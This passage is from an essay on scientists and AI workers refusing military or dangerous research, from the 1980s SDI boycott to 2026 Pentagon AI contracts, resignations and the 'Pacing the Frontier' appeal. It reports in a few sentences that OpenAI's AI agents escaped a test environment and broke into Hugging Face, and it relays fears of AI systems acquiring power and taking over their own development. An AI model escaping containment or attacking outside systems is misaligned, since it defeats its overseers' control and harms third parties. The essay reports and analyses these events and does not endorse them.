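But SDIO could always find another expert to disagree with one man, as Parnas had predicted in his letter. The thousands of signatures showed Congress that he was not an isolated eccentric. The two refusals probably helped each other, but there is no evidence that either alone changed the budget. Parnas did not expect his own decision to stop SDI. He thought the programme would end only if everyone who knew that a trustworthy shield was impossible refused to take part. Too many people were willing to do the work. Parnas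 said scientists kept telling him that SDI was "good for my laboratory", even though they knew Reagan's version of it was not real.

Roy Woodruff, who managed research on the X-ray laser at Livermore, made a narrower protest than the boycotters but faced worse consequences. In October 1985 he resigned as associate director because he thought Edward Teller and a colleague had misled top officials about the laser's progress. He stayed at the laboratory and still supported the research. According to Nadis, Woodruff said that managers then demoted him to an entry-level job where he would get no assignments that made him visible.

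### Effects on scientists and the public

The boycott made refusal a more familiar choice among scientists. Andy Ruina, an engineer at Cornell, thought its value lay in "advertising the idea that scientists can refuse to work on things". Wright recalled that people in Cornell's computer room talked about Star Wars for weeks. Students at MIT asked the university to guarantee that nobody would lose funding for refusing military research. In September 1987 campaigners inspired by the boycott began circulating a pledge against research on biological and chemical weapons. Several hundred people signed it within two months. According to Bridger, the American Mathematical Society had voted by 1988 not to take part in anything that people could interpret as support for SDI.

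The general public heard much less about the boycott. After a talk in Philadelphia, a man told Wright that the scientists' refusal to take the money had convinced him. But when Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott. If so many committed opponents of the arms race didn't know about it, it can hardly have changed many other voters' minds.

### Historians' verdicts and the fate of SDI

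Nadis concluded in 1988 that the boycott had clearly had an effect, but that it might be impossible to measure. The second claim is sounder than the first, because Nadis may have been inclined to overrate refusals. He also believed that the eighteen West German scientists of 1957 had "completely killed" a government bomb project, which gives them far too much credit. Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* focuses less on the budget than on how the boycotters mixed scientific and political language, which she thinks both helped and constrained them.

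Bridger emphasises the unusual number of scientists who spoke out, but in her later book, *Scientists at War*, she finds that they could not stop the government from committing massive resources to SDI. She suggests that elite scientists had lost influence as defence research spread to newer companies and less prestigious universities. Hymans (2016), in a review of the book, doubts that this explains enough. He proposes that professors had lost power to administrators within their own universities, and that Reagan's appeal rested on faith, which technical arguments could not change.

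Hymans may be right about Reagan, but the boycott's organisers were mainly trying to persuade Congress, which was already giving Reagan much less than he asked for. Bridger's verdict and the budget figures are compatible, because the scientists may have helped to limit SDI even though they failed to stop it.

The signers had also feared that SDI would speed up the arms race, and the outcome was mixed. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Some analysts Goodwin quoted thought that SDI had helped bring Gorbachev into negotiations. Gorbachev later stopped making limits on SDI a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December 1987.

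By then SDI's managers were already turning from lasers to interceptor rockets. After the Cold War, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack, and the Clinton administration dropped the plan for weapons in space. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and in 2004 began installing interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a small number of missiles from a country such as North Korea. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space.

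## Refusals over military AI since 2018

On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew a Pentagon contract that thousands of them had protested against. The SDI boycott never won such a clear concession. Google's employees were opposing a single contract that their own employer could end, whereas the professors who refused SDI money had no say over the contractors and weapons laboratories that did most of the work. But Google could still sign other military contracts, and in 2026 it agreed to let the American military use its Gemini AI models for "any lawful purpose".

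### Google staff against Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance drone footage as part of selecting targets. In March 2018, Google employees wrote to the company's executives that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel its Maven contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. CNET's *Project Maven* reported 3,100 signers in April, and Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported more than 4,000 by the start of June.

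About a dozen employees also resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee complained of being "less and less impressed" with how managers listened to people's concerns, so the company's response to the protest was also driving people out. A dozen departures could not slow a company of Google's size, but they probably mattered as a warning that more of the 4,000 signers might follow.

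Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, announced at a staff meeting that Google would let the contract lapse in 2019. The signers had asked the company to cancel it immediately. Greene also promised not to pursue similar contracts, according to a celebratory email to the signers that Bloomberg News saw.

Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This pledge was much narrower than the ban on military work that the signers wanted. It might not have excluded Maven, because software that picks out objects in drone footage is not itself a weapon. In practice Google was more cautious than its principles required. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the protest made the company wary of any project for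 the American defence industry.

Google's staff had kept their employer out of Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, who took over the work. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, became the best known of them.

### Google drops the weapons exclusion

In February 2025 Google revised its principles and removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google could end it on its own because it was a company policy and not a term of anyone's employment contract. The 4,000 signers had asked Google to refuse military work but had not promised to refuse it themselves. Researchers at Shinshu University in Japan were in a similar position later that year, when the university lifted its ban on applying for defence ministry money.

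While the exclusion lasted, staff who objected to weapons work could stay at Google without having to refuse anything, and managers who wanted a weapons contract would first have had to abandon a public promise. Google dropped that promise more than a year before the Gemini deal became public, so employees who opposed the deal could no longer accuse the company of breaking its own rules.

### A pledge with no one to enforce it

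While Google was deciding what to do about Maven, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, was preparing a refusal pledge for the whole field. Signers of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. They argue that nobody would be responsible for the decision to kill if such weapons were used, and that one group acting alone could start an arms race. They also call on governments to outlaw them, and say they will hold themselves to their promise until governments do.

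The institute announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), some of them had already signed letters asking the United Nations to consider regulation, but this was the first time they had promised not to develop the weapons themselves. By August 2026 the total had roughly doubled, to 5,218.

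Anyone can sign the autonomous weapons pledge through a form on the institute's website. The organisations listed include University College London, but also a property investment firm and the Sisters of St. Francis, neither of which was likely to build weapons. The SDI pledge had the same weakness, but its signers refused money from a named office, so a colleague could have found out whether one of them had taken it. The autonomous weapons pledge names nobody to check on signers and sets no penalty for breaking it.

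Some signers could make a difference. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed as individuals, as did Elon Musk and Google's Jeff Dean. Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, have since accepted the Pentagon's demand to be free to use their models for any lawful purpose. So has Microsoft, where Suleyman now runs AI.

Those agreements do not prove that any of these signers has broken the pledge. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that models like Gemini are too big and too slow to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems. But signers also promised not to support the use of autonomous weapons, and Google has given up much of its power to prevent that use. Under its agreement, the technology "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told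 Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to comply. Since the military will run the models on classified networks, outsiders have little chance of finding out whether it does.

### The KAIST boycott

Three months before the Stockholm announcement, a much smaller group of AI researchers boycotted KAIST, South Korea's top university, and got a response within hours. KAIST had opened a military AI laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the laboratory was working on unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. The researchers were also worried about Hanwha, which they said had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot.

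On 4 April 2018, 56 researchers from 30 countries announced that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its staff or take part in its research programmes until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Fortune, 2018). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

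The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems or killer robots" and would do no research on weapons without meaningful human control, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends*. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who organised it, said he and his colleagues had first asked KAIST for assurances privately, more than a month earlier. They got a clear answer only after they went public, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*.

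KAIST could easily satisfy the boycotters, since it denied ever having planned such weapons and they had not asked it to close the laboratory or end its partnership with Hanwha. Nobody arranged to inspect the centre's work, and "meaningful human control" is vague enough to allow a good deal of military research. The boycott therefore secured a public promise, but it is unclear whether it changed any project. KAIST made the promise quickly, probably because the 56 researchers were withholding cooperation it wanted and said exactly what it had to do to regain it.

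### Anthropic's refusal and its rivals' staff

In 2026 the leading refuser was a company, Anthropic. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. These details come from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

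Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, whereas the Maven petitioners had wanted Google to refuse military work in general. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which left open the possibility of allowing them later, but it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Employees who agreed with those two limits could rely on the company to refuse for them, but an employee who objected to all military uses of Claude would still have had to act alone.

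The government's response was far harsher than anything the SDI signers had faced. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Courts have disagreed about whether it was lawful, because Hegseth acted under two statutes. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military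 operation to fail. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the ruling.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers, as OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar terms. But Anthropic's refusal gave employees at those companies two specific limits to demand, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking their employers to insist on them.

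OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's position. When it then signed its own agreement, some of its staff protested, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. The protest may have helped to secure better terms, but the staff's influence can't be separated from the customers'.

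### Why Google did not give way again

When news of Google's likely deal with the American military leaked in April, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against it. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan anonymously that the number had risen to about 1,000 by early May. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote on social media that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He called it "shameful" that Google could not veto how the military used its models and had promised to modify safety filters at the government's request. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

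As in 2018, the employees opposed a specific contract at a single company, so it was clear what they wanted and who could grant it, but they did not succeed. Several changes had weakened them since 2018. About a quarter as many people signed, and some staff knew about neither the letter nor the deal, because Google had never clearly announced the negotiations. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said Google learned from that protest to restrict internal discussion, closing many staff mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs had made tech workers less willing to confront their employers, and that managers now hoped AI could replace some of them.

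Google's managers also had more to fear from the government than in 2018. They could point out that their competitors had accepted the same terms and that refusing could carry serious legal and business risks, as the Pentagon had just shown by blacklisting Anthropic. An employer in that position will give in to its staff only if losing them would hurt it more than losing the government's goodwill. That was at least plausible in 2018, but in 2026 the DeepMind researcher hoped only that staff could use their remaining influence to get more transparency from management.

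Military work is also harder to refuse on Gemini than it was on Maven. An engineer who objected to Maven, which analysed drone footage, could ask to move to another project at Google. But people who improve Gemini for students and office workers also improve it for the Pentagon. As the researcher put it, "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways". Someone who wants no part in the military uses of a general model may have to stop working on it altogether.

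### The DeepMind union ballot

Some of DeepMind's London staff are trying to win a right of refusal that Google could not withdraw by itself. Concern about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza prompted much of the campaign. In May 2026, 98% of the DeepMind employees who voted in a ballot of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members backed a request for union recognition (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Only union members voted, so the result is a poor guide to opinion in the whole office.

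Google declined to recognise the Communication Workers Union and its partner, Unite, voluntarily, but agreed to talks through a public conciliation service. If such talks fail, British unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise them, according to Reuters. As of 1 December, the 1,200 staff had not yet voted in the election that will decide whether the union represents them. The union needs more votes for than against, but its organisers also hope that more than half the office will vote.

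Winning the ballot would not by itself give anyone the right to refuse a project. Steinhorn reported that DeepMind argues staff can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. When Google turned down the unions in May, it likewise described their request as bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). If the company is right, the union would have to persuade it to discuss ethics as well, perhaps by threatening to strike.

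It may have the strength to do so. The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and that the company is so worried about losing them that it has had no layoffs in years. The organisers have an interest in saying so, but a recent resignation suggests that management is nervous. Sofia Liguori, a physicist who had been part of the union campaign, left DeepMind because she believed its military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She then published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind. The company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff. Her public resignation has therefore begun to make it easier for colleagues to speak out, although the military contracts remain in place.

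A contractual right to refuse would protect objectors better than Google's old principles did, because the company could not remove it by editing a web page. It would also spare them from choosing between their conscience and their job. But it might not stop any project, since Google could give the work to willing staff at DeepMind's dozen or so other offices in Europe and North America. The right would also be hard to apply to general models unless the union and Google agreed on what counts as working on a military use of Gemini.

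The organisers feel they have to act soon, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. One told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seem more worried about the technology's risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts, but that this fear might lead them to form their own unions.

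## Resignations and staff appeals at frontier AI companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. Six weeks before resigning, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' appeal to the US government. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), had also signed it. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and stayed in his job.

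### Earlier departures

Other people had left AI companies over safety since 2023, but few objected to building advanced AI at all. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He was 75 and ready to retire, and he said Google had behaved responsibly.

Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor whose founders had left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, as Fortune noted. Anthropic also trains frontier models, so Leike was objecting to the way OpenAI did the work.

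Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take shares back from former staff. Zoë Hitzig had a narrower complaint when she left OpenAI early in 2026. She wrote in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could let the company manipulate users with what they had confided to the chatbot.

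The closest precedent for Coxon was Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and he planned to study poetry. But he had worked on safeguards, whereas Coxon gave up work on making models more capable.

### Coxon's reasons

Coxon explained himself in seven short posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

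Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in how much was at stake. In his view Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so felt obliged to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He objected to the danger and also to who was taking the gamble, because he thought a decision of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

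In an interview for Axios the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He also thought that people sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI or China to justify pressing ahead. He did not reveal any particular misconduct, although newspapers called him a whistleblower. He had resigned over a forecast, and most of the evidence for it was already public. In July, for example, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

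Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do. That is a fair criticism as far as the general public is concerned, but Coxon did make suggestions to governments and colleagues. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. He urged researchers at the companies to "call for different conditions" instead of quietly carrying on because "it's happening anyway", but he did not ask them to resign.

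Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Staff must stay for six months before they own any, and he told Mills that he had been there for four. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry.

His short stay also limits what he could know about Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, relays a report that Coxon joined only in July and critics' claim that he stayed six weeks. His name on the July statement shows that he was there by the 28th, but not when he arrived. Whichever date is right, he had spent most of his three years at OpenAI.

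### The replies

By 13 September the first of Coxon's posts had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Paddo thinks the difference arose because colleagues replied to Coxon's resignation but had stayed silent after earlier ones.

Hubinger answered within hours that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc quoted him as adding that the company was making a sincere effort but still had no plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought the risk from current models was low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon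 "much more than I disagree with him".

These replies probably helped the posts spread, but they were not the only reason. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within a quarter of an hour. Some sceptics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign, while Paddo sees it as an ordinary press embargo. Paddo's explanation is more plausible, since Coxon wanted people to hear his reasons. The public was also paying unusual attention to the subject that week. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and on the day Coxon resigned it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

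Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, since nobody can measure such a risk. His statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is more informative. It was the most telling account of the company's position that outsiders got, and it came from someone who had stayed. Hubinger was in charge of finding a plan, and he admitted there was none while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

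He might not have given it that week if Coxon had not resigned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) credits Coxon with prompting a "slew" of others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. But some senior people had already spoken. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Coxon made it easier for colleagues to voice their fear, but those who replied to him did not leave the industry as he had.

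### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Staff of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field.

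The staff asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to use the tools yet, and they left open what the tools should be, who would decide to use them and how dangerous AI would have to become first. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that applied to all of them at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

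The number of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They included Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Recruiters and salespeople also signed, so the letter is not purely a statement by scientists. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a count from the evening of 28 July.

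| Company | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share for Google is probably too high, because the staff figure seems to leave out parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, where some of the signers work. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

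### Why it was an appeal and not a refusal

No signer of "Pacing the Frontier" promised to stop doing anything, and they could hardly have agreed on such a promise. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI as Coxon once did, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. All three could support preparing for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

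Most signers were not defying their employers either. On 4 June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and both it and OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the statement. Staff and managers were lobbying Washington together in 2026, whereas the Google staff who opposed Project Maven in 2018 had wanted their own managers to give up a contract.

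This makes signing weak evidence of personal courage, though 267 of the first 1,134 signers still withheld their names. Signing is better evidence of how widely people inside the companies shared the concern. In 1945, James Franck's committee also objected without refusing, but it had to write in secret for officials who had nearly decided.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagreed over whether AI had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Signers had written only that a good future was "not guaranteed". Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording, but he thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because fewer people would have signed a plainer statement. He was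 probably right about the signatures, but the vague wording also meant that officials could support the request without accepting that the danger was urgent.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

An earlier statement, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, demanded much more. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments were to keep until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 800 people had signed by that day, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000.

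The signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another founder of modern AI), five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also reports that in a poll the institute commissioned, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the call was not a ban in the usual sense, but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

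Like the employees' statement, this one asks other people to act. A researcher at a frontier company could sign it and keep working on superintelligence without breaking a promise. Most of the 50,000 had no means of building superintelligence, so they would have given up nothing by promising not to. By contrast, many of the professors who refused SDI money in 1985 could have received it. The conditional pledge drafted for AI researchers in 2026 would bind its signers, but only once enough of their colleagues had joined.

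Some companies have promised to pause their own work if its risks become too great. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Anthropic then removed the commitment, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. OpenAI's policy still commits it to pause if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A company that makes such a promise also decides when it applies, and can remove it if keeping it becomes too burdensome.

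### The case for staying

Amodei has made the fullest case for staying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that as early as 2016 he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, if many organisations can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal that careful people are among them.

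Amodei also thinks that refusing would have bad consequences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He hoped that a careful, profitable company would push its competitors to become safer, which he called a "race to the top".

The argument depends on whether the careful company changes what its competitors do. Anthropic's decision in February counts against it, because the company gave up a safety commitment in response to competition. Some of its staff have described the same pressure. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks and would eventually reach problems that needed more time. He concluded that the whole field needed a way to slow down, not that he should leave.

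The case for staying is strongest for people like Perez and Hubinger. If Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, someone has to look for one, and researchers with access to the most capable models are well placed to do so. The case is weaker for pretraining researchers, whose work brings the dangerous systems closer. They can still argue that Anthropic needs strong models to have any influence over its rivals, though Coxon thought this same reasoning had locked the company into the race.

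### The case for leaving

Coxon's argument about legitimacy applies even if Anthropic is as careful as Amodei hopes, because the company would still be risking everyone's life without their consent. Karpf (2026) makes a related objection from outside the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

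An employee who shares Coxon's view on legitimacy isn't obliged to resign and could campaign for regulation from inside, as several commenters on "Pacing the Frontier" did. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, for example, called for binding oversight because the risks were too great to leave to voluntary commitments. Coxon's other reason was personal responsibility. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. Someone who answers no has a reason to stop even if the training goes ahead without them.

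Leaving also made Coxon more credible. He asked why developers are still building AI if they truly believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Amodei have answers, but a sceptic can suspect them of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. That suspicion is harder to apply to Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic shares and his career in the field.

Coxon's credibility also had limits. His resignation showed what he believed, but many of his most important claims were about the private opinions of others. Readers had good reason to accept those claims only once Hubinger, Marks and Benton had confirmed them, which they could do with authority because they still worked at Anthropic. The episode therefore gives some support to both resigning and staying, though it would have been much less persuasive if everyone who agreed with Coxon had either kept quiet or left years before.

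### Washington's response

The Trump administration did not take up the employees' request in the weeks after they made it. Altman said at the end of July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. But on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection to the United States slowing down alone did not answer the employees, who had asked for an international effort so that it would not have to.

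The government had a framework for reviewing new models, but paddo noted in September that it was voluntary and unpublished. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

In Congress, Coxon's posts drew attention from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called them "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, cited the fears of people building AI in support of legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Straits Times reported on 9 September that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator existed, but Fortune reported a day later that Sanders would introduce one soon. Sanders was already drafting a bill before Coxon resigned, so Coxon did not inspire it.

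The state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws had also already called on the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development, in a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote of the need to "pace the frontier", the employees' phrase, so the July statement had probably influenced at least their wording. Alex Bores, a leading New York legislator, doubted the companies' sincerity, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

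### Changes at the companies

OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, soon after the statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and resumed under tighter controls. The Hugging Face attack is a much better explanation for the pause than the statement. Altman had described the attack as the first security breach he felt "viscerally", and said at the end of July that it had forced the company to pause training.

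Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up, and Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Amodei gave reasons for the essay other than the resignation, including the speed of progress since the summer. He had also signed the July statement, and Anthropic had been calling for a way to coordinate a pause since June. He would probably have written something similar if Coxon had not resigned, though the resignation may have affected when he published the essay and certainly gave it a larger audience.

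Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. Amodei did not adopt this remedy, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concluded that agreeing with Coxon had "cost nothing and changed nothing", which was a reasonable verdict in mid-September.

By November Amodei was more specific. His second essay proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. The speed limit is the principle that concerns pacing the frontier itself. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei still asserted,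 without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

Evaluators with the same access as employees could tell the public some of what it learned in September from Coxon and Hubinger, without anyone having to resign or embarrass their employer. But Amodei was still proposing such rules for a future law. In the meantime, Anthropic could withdraw its voluntary steps, as it had withdrawn its promise to halt.

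## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

Hans Bethe said in 1968 that if he had not worked on the hydrogen bomb, somebody else would have. Eugene Wigner thought someone would have invented it by 1960 even without Edward Teller, and Jacob Coxon complained in 2026 that AI researchers carried on because they believed the technology was coming anyway. Set out in steps, the argument from replaceability is that taking such a job is not wrong:

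1. Taking a job is wrong only if it leaves the world worse off than refusing it would.
2. If a scientist refuses the job, the employer will hire someone else.
3. The replacement will do the work at least as well.
4. Refusing will have no other good effects.
5. So the scientist does nothing wrong by taking the job.

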